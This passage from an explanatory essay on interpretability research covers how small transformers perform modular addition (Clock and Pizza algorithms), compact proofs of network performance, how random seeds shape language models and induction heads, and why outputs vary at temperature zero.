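| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

All five runs finished memorising after about 1,400 passes, but they began to generalise at different times. Their final losses are almost the same.

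A person who knows only that these networks add by rotation can predict their answers, but can't predict which part of a network they would have to remove to break it, because that depends on the seed. Removing frequency 14 badly damages the main network, but would probably have no effect on the network from seed 2, which relies on frequencies 40, 44 and 53.

### The Clock and the Pizza

A change in architecture can make a bigger difference. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. In some of these networks, they fixed the attention so that it always weighted both numbers equally. These networks also learned to add perfectly, but Zhong and colleagues argued that the networks used a different method, which they called the *Pizza*, instead of the rotation method, which they called the *Clock*.

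The Clock algorithm has to multiply sines and cosines of a by sines and cosines of b to get the angle of their sum. Attention can do this because it multiplies information from one token by a weight that depends on the others. If the attention weights are fixed, attention can only average the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint between two points on the circle.

The midpoint is enough to find the answer. With p = 7, the midpoint between 5 and 4 lies at 231.4 degrees. Doubling that gives 462.9 degrees, the same angle as before, and so the answer 2. The midpoint between 0 and 2, which also add up to 2, lies exactly opposite, at 51.4 degrees. Doubling that gives 102.9 degrees, which is the same direction as 462.9. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify which line the midpoint is on. The regions nearest to each line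 divide the circle like slices of a pizza.

Doubling an angle in this way needs only absolute values, which an MLP can compute easily. Its neurons apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so two neurons can produce |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The Pizza's score for answer c is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. This factor makes the right answer harder to distinguish when the two inputs are almost opposite each other on the circle. For 5 + 4 the factor is 0.901, and the right answer scores 0.339 higher than the nearest wrong answers. For 6 + 3, which has the same answer but nearly opposite inputs, the factor is 0.223 and the margin is only 0.084. The Clock's margin is 0.377 for both sums. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that a pair that is nearly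 opposite on one is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in such a network, it got 32.8% of sums right. It got 91.4% right with three circles and 100% with all six. A network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

"The Clock and the Pizza" used two measurements to tell the methods apart. One compares how a score responds to a small change in a's embedding with how it responds to a small change in b's. The two effects were almost identical in the network with fixed attention (99% similarity) and quite different in the ordinary one (33%). I would not put much weight on this as evidence of a learned method, because fixed attention adds the two embeddings together before the MLP, which more or less guarantees the result.

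The other, more informative measurement is how much the score of the right answer depends on the difference between a and b. It runs from 0, where the difference fully determines the score, to 1, where it has no influence. The Pizza formula has an extra factor that depends on this difference, which the Clock formula lacks. The measurement was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

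They then varied how much ordinary attention a network had, from none to the full amount. Networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock at a certain level of attention, and that level was higher for wider networks. Some networks near the boundary may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

Many of their networks fitted neither description. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but by Zhong and colleagues' strict test, only 34% of their one-layer networks had circular embeddings. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. In the rest, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained.

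Yip and colleagues later filled the hole in the middle for the Pizza. They found that each neuron in the MLP mostly works at one frequency, and that it shifts its output wave by twice as much as its input wave. The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle. This pattern is a standard way to estimate the area under a curve, by cutting it into thin strips and adding up their areas. Each neuron contributes one strip, and with infinitely many neurons the total would be

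∫ ReLU[cos(θ/2 + φ)] · cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − γ),

where θ is the angle of a + b, γ is the angle of c, and φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs, and its 512 neurons come close to it. Yip and colleagues found the same structure in another 150 networks.

### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and 0 when divided by 5. The first remainder narrows the number to 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14, and the second narrows it to 0, 5 or 10, so it must be 5.

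A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 can't be split into smaller factors, so McCracken and colleagues use approximate lists. In the example with p = 7, a neuron at frequency 1 that responds most strongly to the answer 2 also responds to 1 and 3, which are next to it on the circle. At frequency 2 the numbers go round the circle in a different order (0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3), so a neuron that responds most strongly to 2 also responds to 5 and 6, and only 2 is on both lists. The network combines the lists by adding scores, which is why the right answer stands out in the table above.

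They prove that a network needs few frequencies to do this if each neuron follows a single wave. For p = 113, by their formula, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer beats every other by more than 0.4, when each frequency can contribute at most 1. The five networks of Nanda and colleagues use three to five frequencies. A modulus a hundred times as large would need only eight for the same chance of a proportionate lead. In experiments with networks of one to four layers, with and without attention, and with prime and composite moduli, the number of frequencies grew slowly, as the theory predicts.

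Later that year, most of the same team published *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They grouped the neurons in each representation and compared the groups' shapes across hundreds of circuits. They conclude that networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention learn equivalent shapes, and that it was a mistake to treat the two designs as producing distinct circuits. Yip and colleagues had already found that the Clock and the Pizza are harder to tell apart than their formulas suggest, because supposed Pizza networks also use waves at twice each key frequency. These waves compensate for the pairs that the Pizza handles badly and bring the scores closer to the Clock's.

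Everyone in this dispute can list what the networks do for every possible input, and none of the trained networks behaves randomly. The dispute is about which differences count, and that depends on how much detail a description includes.

| What the description specifies | Which networks match |
|---|---|
| The task: add and keep the remainder | All that add correctly, even one that has stored every answer |
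| Approximate lists from several frequencies, combined by adding scores | Clock and Pizza networks, but not a stored table |
| Whether the network multiplies the inputs or averages them | The five networks of Nanda and colleagues, but not a Clock and a Pizza |
| The frequencies | None of those five |
| The weights | Only exact copies |

In Marr's terms, the middle three rows all describe the algorithm. McCracken and colleagues accept this, and compare their abstract algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. Their description is useful for predicting how many frequencies a new network will need, but predicting what happens when someone cuts a network down to one circle requires the finer distinction between Pizza and Clock networks. Zhong and colleagues found that a Pizza network cut down this way fails completely for certain differences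 between a and b, while a Clock network's accuracy doesn't depend on the difference.

An abstract description also risks fitting every network. This one at least rules out a network that only looks up answers in a stored table, and the non-circular networks offer a further test. Some of them may fit the description, since the curves that Zhong and colleagues saw resemble plots of waves of different frequencies against each other.

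### From addition to multiplication

Multiplication modulo a prime looked harder to explain than addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) warned that exact analysis would be difficult for operations other than addition, and studies of multiplication reported that trained networks use all frequencies instead of a few. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) argues that those researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order.

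Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every number from 1 to 6:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

We can multiply 6 by 4 by finding them in the bottom row and adding the powers above them, which gives 3 + 4 = 7. The powers repeat after six steps, so 7 counts as 1, and the answer is the number below 1, which is 3. Ordinary multiplication agrees, since 6 × 4 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The power is called the number's discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication into addition.

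Nguyen trained a transformer with the same design as Nanda and colleagues' model to multiply modulo 113. With the numbers sorted by their discrete logarithms, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons each worked mainly at one frequency. In the ordinary order, none did. The network appears to multiply by running the Clock algorithm on the logarithms.

Both analyses used the same weights, so a tangled result can reflect the analyst's choice of coordinates. But Nguyen's evidence is weaker than the evidence for addition, because it consists of patterns in the weights and activations, without ablations to show that the network depends on them. Nguyen also found the mechanism in only about 80% of random seeds, and doesn't claim that it is the only possible one.

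### Proving how well a network performs

Researchers usually decide for themselves how good an explanation has to be. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well, and the proof should take less work than running the network on every input.

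Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a different random seed, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Each network has a single attention head and no MLP, and on average they are right 99.92% of the time. They all work in much the same way: the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Attention increases by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one, so if the input contains 50, 49, 48 and 20, the head gives about 73% of its attention to 50, 21% to 49 and 6% to 48.

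The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to try all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. This *brute-force* proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding. At the other extreme, it takes no work to prove that the accuracy is at least zero. Researchers call a bound *vacuous* when it gives practically no information. Between these extremes, a *compact* proof takes much less work than brute force and guarantees an accuracy that is lower than the true one but still worth knowing.

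One of their compact proofs relies on how attention mixes information. If the network correctly returns 50 for inputs made only of 50, 31 and 20, and for inputs made only of 50, 31 and 7, then it must also return 50 for the input 20, 7, 50, 31. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues call it *cubic* because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

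Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Since attention rises steadily with a number's size, a proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and check only the worst case in that group. The work in these *sub-cubic* proofs grows roughly with the square of how many different numbers the network can receive. If the numbers went up to 127 instead of 63, brute force would take about 32 times as much work, the cubic proof 8 times and a sub-cubic proof 4 times.

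| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Average guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Best sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat this as a tension between two of their explanatory virtues, accuracy and simplicity. They measure accuracy by the strength of the guarantee and simplicity by the shortness of the proof.

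The last column measures understanding by *unexplained dimensionality*, the number of values still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming that the explanation behind the proof is correct. For a black box, that means 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion values. Knowing how the network's parts fit together reduces this to about 16,000, and knowing the finer details of the mechanism roughly halves that. By this measure even the best explanations leave a lot out, since they still require about as many values as the network has weights (8,320). Gross and colleagues say they couldn't find a short way to check the part that copies a number to the output, and suspect that this is because they don't understand how it does so.

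In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) show why a wrong explanation of a network cannot produce a false guarantee about its performance. Their checking program uses the explanation to build an idealised network, calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds the others in that network, and then works out how much the real network's scores could differ. It counts an input as correct only if the difference is too small to change the answer. If the explanation is bad, the idealised network is far from the real one and the guarantee is weak.

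Wu and colleagues used this to settle a dispute of the kind that ablations had left open. Two earlier teams had published different algorithms for the same networks, which combine rearrangements of a set of objects, such as swapping the first two of five cards and then reversing the row. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either explanation. They found structure that both teams had missed, and their new explanation gave a proof three times as fast as brute force. For 45% of the networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The other 55% presumably contain something that the new explanation leaves out or can't bound tightly.

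### Why small errors add up

The networks of Gross and colleagues find the largest number with 99.92% accuracy, using a method that can be described in a sentence or two. However, the best sub-cubic proof guarantees only 70.2% accuracy. Each weight matrix contains a clear pattern plus small deviations that follow no known rule, and most of the gap comes from these deviations, which the explanation omits. A proof has to assume the most harmful values they could take, whereas an ordinary ablation would replace them with an average.

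Suppose two parts of a network each add either 5 or −5 to the right answer's score, always with opposite signs, so their total is zero. Someone who knows this can ignore both parts, but otherwise they must allow for both adding −5 at once, a loss of 10. Gross and colleagues use a trick that recovers some of this information by tracking what two parts have in common. Without it, the guarantee for the best sub-cubic proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

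Multiplying matrices makes this worse. The amount of attention a number receives depends on a product of four matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

These deviations are fixed numbers that anyone can read, so nothing about them is random when the network runs. Gross and colleagues call them "noise", which is accurate only in the sense that nobody knows a short description of them. In practice such errors mostly cancel, much as a hundred coin tosses rarely all come up heads. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for this, and suggest that researchers might give up strict guarantees and estimate what typically happens instead. That would mean using probabilities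 to describe a deterministic system, as an explanation of GPT-2's seven errors in a thousand would.

This also limits how well proof length can measure understanding. A weak guarantee may mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right but the leftovers are hard to bound. A short proof also may not teach anyone anything, and Gross and colleagues admit that theirs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks. The method seems most useful for comparing explanations of the same network, as Wu and colleagues did, because both explanations then have the same leftovers.

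### Whether proofs can cover larger networks

The networks of Gross and colleagues have no MLP, while almost every practical language model has many. Yip and colleagues made progress on this gap by describing the MLP in the Pizza algorithm as estimating an area. This let them bound its error without trying every pair of inputs, using a calculation whose length grows in proportion to the number of weights. The proof covers only one small layer that adds numbers, and people had to do a great deal of work to find the explanation first.

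*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand. A *crosscoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it describes the activity of many layers at once with a single dictionary of features. The paper gives a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes. The proof follows the model layer by layer and keeps a running limit on the error:

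error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error,

where K is the most that the layer could magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error of one layer.

Much of the new error arises because features interact. Suppose one feature adds 3 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 2. The neuron's output is ReLU(1) = 1, but adding the outputs for each feature alone gives 3 + 0 = 3. The error would be small if one feature dominated each neuron. In a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories, the largest feature averaged only 30% of the total. Penalising interactions while training the crosscoder raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. Raising it to 80% made the crosscoder's description of the model's activity about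 20% less accurate.

The result is still far from a useful proof. The researchers got non-vacuous bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model, and they say the procedure isn't yet practical for large models. Other groups are working on guarantees for smaller claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, is about automatic circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

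Even a method that kept the errors under control would need a precise statement to prove. Every addition problem has one right answer, but nobody can write down a formula for the right answer to most of what people ask a language model. The crosscoder proof therefore bounds the model's loss on a given set of texts, although running the model on those texts gives the exact loss. A proof would be far more useful if it covered inputs that nobody has tried, for example by guaranteeing that a model never reveals a password. Testing every prompt is impossible, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just twenty tokens.

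## One recipe trained many times: what random seeds change in language models

Nanda and colleagues trained their five addition networks with one recipe, but each network used different frequencies because it had a different random seed. A language model has far more weights in which such differences could arise. Companies rarely train their largest models more than once, so they can't check which of a model's inner workings would have changed with another seed.

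Differences between seeds don't prevent anyone from finding out what a given model computes, because its weights stay the same once training ends. Researchers traced how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" over "John" without needing to know its seed. The seed matters when someone asks why a training recipe produces models that compute a particular thing, because the answer has to hold for runs that nobody has examined. If a certain attention head appears in all ten of ten runs, something in the recipe probably produces it, but if it appears in only one, the explanation also has to include whatever was special about that run.

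A person can answer either of these questions without being able to answer the other. For example, a surveyor can map every bend in a river without knowing why rivers meander, and knowing why rivers meander isn't enough to draw the map.

Repeating a run with the same seed only produces the same model. Researchers have to change the seed and compare the resulting models to find out what it affects.

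### Fifty training runs

To make such comparisons possible, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 language models and added five existing ones, giving ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All 50 used the same code, settings and text, about 300 billion tokens of English documents. The seed determined the starting weights and how the program shuffled the documents and packed them into training sequences.

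In behaviour, models of the same size got similar scores on multiple-choice tests, with two exceptions among the 50. But similar scores don't require similar answers. Two models that are each right 60% of the time could disagree on up to 80% of the questions, if they never got the same question wrong. The researchers therefore also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. When they compared the other seeds with seed 0, κ settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, this would mean the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Someone who knew every answer of one model could therefore predict another seed's answers only moderately well.

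The team also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read linguistic information from the models' activations, such as a word's part of speech or whether two phrases refer to the same person. The probes worked about equally well on models of the same size trained with different seeds. This shows that the information was present in all of these models, but not that later layers used it in the same way.

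The two exceptions were the 410-million-weight models from seeds 3 and 4, whose loss jumped during training. Van der Wal and colleagues described each saved copy of a model by statistics of its weights, such as their overall size and spread, and used a statistical model to sort the copies into five states. Most runs went through the states in order. The two exceptions entered the third state early, skipped the fourth, and later jumped back to an earlier one. They began to deviate long before their test scores suffered. However, the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final score reliably, so the method is more useful for describing a failed run than for predicting one.

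These outliers also show that knowing the seed explains little. Seeds 3 and 4 gave unremarkable models at all four smaller sizes, so the numbers themselves aren't the problem. If the software and hardware repeated every step exactly, anyone could rerun the large model from seed 3 and see its loss jump at the same point. To explain the jump, they would still have to know what went wrong in the weights and why it didn't go wrong in the other eight runs. Part of the answer involves the weight matrices' singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches its input in different directions. In the outliers, the spread of these values rose abnormally and then collapsed as performance dropped. The researchers left the cause of this pattern to future work.

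### Growing apart while improving

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the behaviour of these models in more detail. They took five of the ten seeds at each size and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the probabilities that the models gave to every possible next token. If two models give a token s the probabilities p(s) and q(s), the divergence is the sum of p(s) × ln(p(s)/q(s)) over all tokens.

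Suppose only two words are possible, and one model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% while another gives them 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Identical models would have a divergence of zero. The similarity between seeds, averaged over 4,662 positions in ordinary text, went through four phases.

| Training steps | What the models do | Similarity between seeds |
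|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Give all tokens about the same probability | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Match how common each token is, ignoring context | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Begin to use context | Falls sharply |
| After 2,000 | Make better use of context | Rises slowly, except in the smallest models |

The sharp fall is surprising because every model was getting better at predicting text at the time. The fall could happen if the models learned similar things in different orders. If one learned about football before chemistry and another did the reverse, both would get better at predicting text, but they would differ on both subjects.

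Larger models then became more alike again, while the smallest ended training about as different from each other as they had started. The result for the largest size may understate this return to similarity because the five seeds included one of the two outliers.

The average also doesn't show how the results differed between kinds of words. The models' predictions converged on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, their predictions ended up further apart than before training, when every model gave all tokens about the same probability. An explanation of how one model handles "the" is therefore more likely to apply to models trained with other seeds than an explanation of how it handles an unusual surname.

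Models trained from different seeds can agree without having learned much. In the multiple-choice tests, κ peaked early, at about 0.7, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong answers.

### When induction heads appear

Fehlauer and colleagues noticed that the models began to grow more alike around the time *induction heads* form. An induction head is an attention head that continues a sequence from earlier in the text. If A was followed by B earlier and A appears again, the head raises the score of B.

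Suppose a story introduces a character called Zelda Quine and later mentions "Zelda" again. To keep things simple, treat each name as one token.

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Quine" now contains a record that "Zelda" came just before.
2. At the second "Zelda", the induction head searches the text for a position with that record and finds "Quine".
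3. It copies "Quine" towards the output, which raises its score.

The second head uses the first head's output, so the mechanism normally needs at least two layers. It works even if the name never appeared in the training data. Researchers link induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, but disagree about how much of that ability these heads explain.

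In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) looked for these heads inside models at many points in training. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measured how much attention a head paid to the token that had followed it in the first copy. The heads appeared quite abruptly, after a number of training steps that the following formula predicts:

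steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences that the program processes in each step and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps. With 128 such sequences, it gives about 1,300. Larger batches therefore produce the heads in fewer steps, but the model has read more text by then (170 million tokens instead of 46 million).

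The number of weights in the model made no significant difference. The seed also made little difference in the six set-ups that the researchers repeated with two more seeds each. Predicted and observed timings, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. Part of that correlation comes from the calculation itself, because calculating each timing involves multiplying a number of steps by the same number of tokens per step.

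Aoyama and colleagues also changed the training text to find out why the heads form. Whether they formed depended on how often a token recurs within a sequence and how reliably the token that followed it the first time follows it again. When one token in ten was a repeat, the heads formed if the same continuation followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed only 10% or 20% of the time. Training sequences of 16 tokens or fewer also prevented the heads from forming.

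The formula is a good partial answer to the question about the recipe. It meets Woodward's standard, since it specifies what would have to be different for training to produce models without induction heads, and the seeds tested so far fit it. But it doesn't predict which head will perform induction in the next run.

### The same job in a different layer

*Embryology of a Language Model*, by Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), examines how internal structure develops in four training runs of a very small model. The model has 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads, with no MLPs. Each run used a different seed, which changed the starting weights and the order of the data.

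For each head and each token in a text, the researchers estimated what small changes to the head's weights would do. The head seems to support the token if changes that make the whole model worse also tend to make that token less likely, and to suppress it if they tend to make it more likely. This gives each token 16 numbers, one per head, which a program uses to place the tokens on a flat map with similar tokens close together.

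The maps looked similar for all four seeds, with some differences. The same kinds of tokens, such as word endings and numbers, tended to fall in the same regions. Tokens that complete a repeated sequence moved away from the rest as the induction heads formed. The researchers also found a separate cluster of spaces and line breaks that they hadn't known about, which they call the "spacing fin" and connect with counting spaces.

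The resemblance is evidence of shared structure, but it is coarse. Renumbering the heads would not change the distances between tokens, so the maps can look the same even when different heads perform the same functions. In the main model, a single direction also accounted for about 95% of the variation in the numbers. That direction roughly corresponds to how much the heads as a whole support or suppress a token, and it may explain much of the resemblance between maps.

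The difference between seeds was clearer in individual heads. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how van der Wal and colleagues' smallest model handles words with more than one meaning, such as "lamb", which is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They scored the model by how well the distance between its representations of "lamb" in two sentences matched people's judgments of how related the two meanings were.

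In the main version of this model, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly to the clarifying word before "lamb". Disabling them hurt performance more than disabling two other heads in the same layer. Rivière and Trott compared behaviour and attention in nine further seeds. Performance improved at similar points in training in all of them, and the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

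A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with all their connections doesn't change what the network computes. Its layer does matter, because layer 4 works on the output of layer 3. A tool that monitored the head in layer 3 would be checking the wrong layer in about half of these models. A vaguer account, that some head near the middle of the network attends to the clarifying word, would apply to most of them.

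Rivière and Trott disabled heads only in the main version, so they could compare seeds only by where heads direct their attention. The cause of the difference between seeds is also unclear. They describe the runs as trained on the same tokens in the same order, in which case only the starting weights could explain it. But van der Wal and colleagues, who trained these models, say they also changed the composition of the data batches.

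### Luck in test scores

Differences between seeds can make it hard to tell whether one recipe is better than another. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, encountered this problem when testing changes to the architecture of models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. He compared only the models' behaviour. Between seeds, scores varied by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and by 3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On FDA and SWDE, two tests of finding information in documents, they varied by 9 and 8 points. The variation was similar when he kept the data order fixed and changed only the starting weights.

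A new recipe that scores 2 points higher may just have had a luckier seed. Suppose the scores from one recipe have a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between single runs of two equally good recipes then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a 2-point gap is weak evidence that one recipe is better. With four runs of each recipe, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages drops to 1.4 points, but the experiment takes four times as much compute.

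Van der Wal and colleagues describe language-model training as "largely stable", while Allen-Zhu complains of noise. These descriptions are compatible because Allen-Zhu was looking for much smaller improvements than the gaps in score between van der Wal and colleagues' model sizes. On the tests that the models could do at all, those gaps were mostly large compared with the gaps between seeds.

### Whether training erases its starting point

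If training erased all effects of a network's starting weights, the seed would matter only through the order of the data. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower version of this idea in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, using networks that classify small photographs. They varied the scale of the random starting weights from very small to large, trained ten seeds at each scale, and averaged the accuracy on new photographs for each scale. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest of these averages.

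| Training method | Spread in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Simple gradient descent with small steps, 300 passes through the data | 26.5 |
| The same with 5,000 passes | About 26 |
| Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight | 4.3 |
| Simple gradient descent with larger steps and a strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| A standard, well-tuned recipe | 0.0 |

The networks trained with simple gradient descent and small steps got at least 99.5% of the training photographs right at every scale, so the difference didn't show up in their training results. Training for longer didn't help either.

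A network with just two weights, a and b, shows how a starting point can survive training. It multiplies its input by both weights, and we want it to turn an input of 1 into 35, so the loss is (ab − 35)². If the steps are extremely small, a changes at the rate −2(ab − 35)b and b at the rate −2(ab − 35)a. The quantity a² − b² then changes at the rate

2a × [−2(ab − 35)b] − 2b × [−2(ab − 35)a] = 0,

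so it keeps its starting value for ever. If training starts at a = 5 and b = 1, a² − b² is 24, and the weights end at 7 and 5. If it starts at 1 and 5, they end at 5 and 7. Both networks give the right answer, but their weights still reveal where they started. A penalty on large weights shrinks a² − b² towards zero and so gradually removes this trace. Larger steps also disturb it.

Das and colleagues compared the networks' behaviour and the overall size of their weights, but not their mechanisms. They varied the scale of the starting weights, which is only one part of a network's starting point, so removing the influence of scale may not remove every influence of the seed. For example, Nanda and colleagues trained their addition networks with a penalty on large weights, and the networks' frequencies still depended on the seed. Das and colleagues leave language models to future work.

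### A theory of training

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect the question about recipes to get a general answer from a theory they call *learning mechanics*. It would describe how training proceeds, what networks come to represent, their final weights and how well they perform. It would mostly predict averages and other coarse quantities, and experiments could prove it wrong. They see signs of it in five areas of research.

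- *Solvable cases.* Researchers can work out exactly how some simplified networks learn. The network with two weights is a tiny example.
- *Limits.* Some calculations become much easier for an infinitely wide or deep network, and the results can help explain finite ones.
- *Empirical laws.* Simple formulas describe some overall results of training. Scaling laws, for example, relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of data and computation. The formula for the timing of induction heads is similar in spirit.
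- *Training settings.* Theory can separate the effects of choices such as the step size from the rest of training, and developers can then carry over settings from a small network to a large one.
- *Universal behaviour.* Different networks often develop similar representations, which suggests that the similarity needs a general explanation.

They want the theory to start from the equations of training, since an assumption about what trained weights look like would itself need explaining. They also want it to include the limits of where it works. They expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of the networks people use.

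Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two fields to support each other. For example, interpretability researchers can find the induction heads in a particular model and work out what they do. A theory of training would explain why models trained on ordinary text develop these heads, and predict when they form.

The most serious objection is that training may be too complicated for a theory of this kind, and Simon and colleagues accept that complexity is the main obstacle. Researchers can record every weight and training example, but the parts of the process interact in complicated ways, and nobody has found a simple description of the data. Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about compressing a trained network also apply, since a short theory may be unable to predict the many arbitrary facts that a language model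 learns.

Simon and colleagues reply that a theory doesn't have to predict everything. A map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world and of little use. They argue that simple regularities are already visible despite the complexity. The reply is convincing for quantities such as the loss or the timing of induction heads, which formulas already predict fairly well without describing the contents of the text. Lillicrap and Kording's complaint about comparing a network to a gas doesn't apply here either, since these quantities are averages over whole networks and not over the weights inside one.

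However, they are predicting a future theory and describe present understanding as "primitive", with developers still relying on methods found largely by trial and error. Some features of trained models also have no useful average. In Rivière and Trott's seeds, the average position of the most attentive head would be about layer 3.5, which doesn't exist. A theory could instead predict that about half of the runs will have it in layer 3 and half in layer 4. That would explain something important about the recipe, but a person with one of these models would still have to examine it to find the head.

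## One prompt answered many times: why language models vary at temperature zero

Models trained from different seeds give different answers because they have different weights. A single model's answers to one prompt also vary, mostly because the serving program deliberately draws tokens at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that fixing the seed for these draws makes the variation repeatable if everything else about the run stays the same.

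At temperature zero, language models don't choose tokens at random, but the answers commercial models give to the same prompt still vary, and so do those of open models that people run on their own machines. In September 2025, Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab explained why.

### Rounding, batches and other people's requests

Graphics chips (GPUs) do thousands of calculations at once, and some operations add up the results in whatever order they finish. This was the usual explanation for why language models vary at temperature zero, but running a model normally involves none of these operations. To test the explanation, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit.

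The variation starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of any number. The sum 1230 + 23.4 is 1253.4, which it stores as 1250. If it then adds another 23.4, it gets 1273.4 and stores 1270. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 46.8, and 1230 + 46.8 is 1276.8, which it stores as 1280. The total depends on the order of addition. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

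For each request, the model adds up long lists of products, in an order that depends on how many requests the GPU is processing together. With a large batch of requests, the program can give each of the GPU's cores whole sums to compute. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the program may split each sum among several cores and then add their partial totals. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition.

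The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Their number therefore affects the rounding, though their texts don't become part of anyone else's answer.

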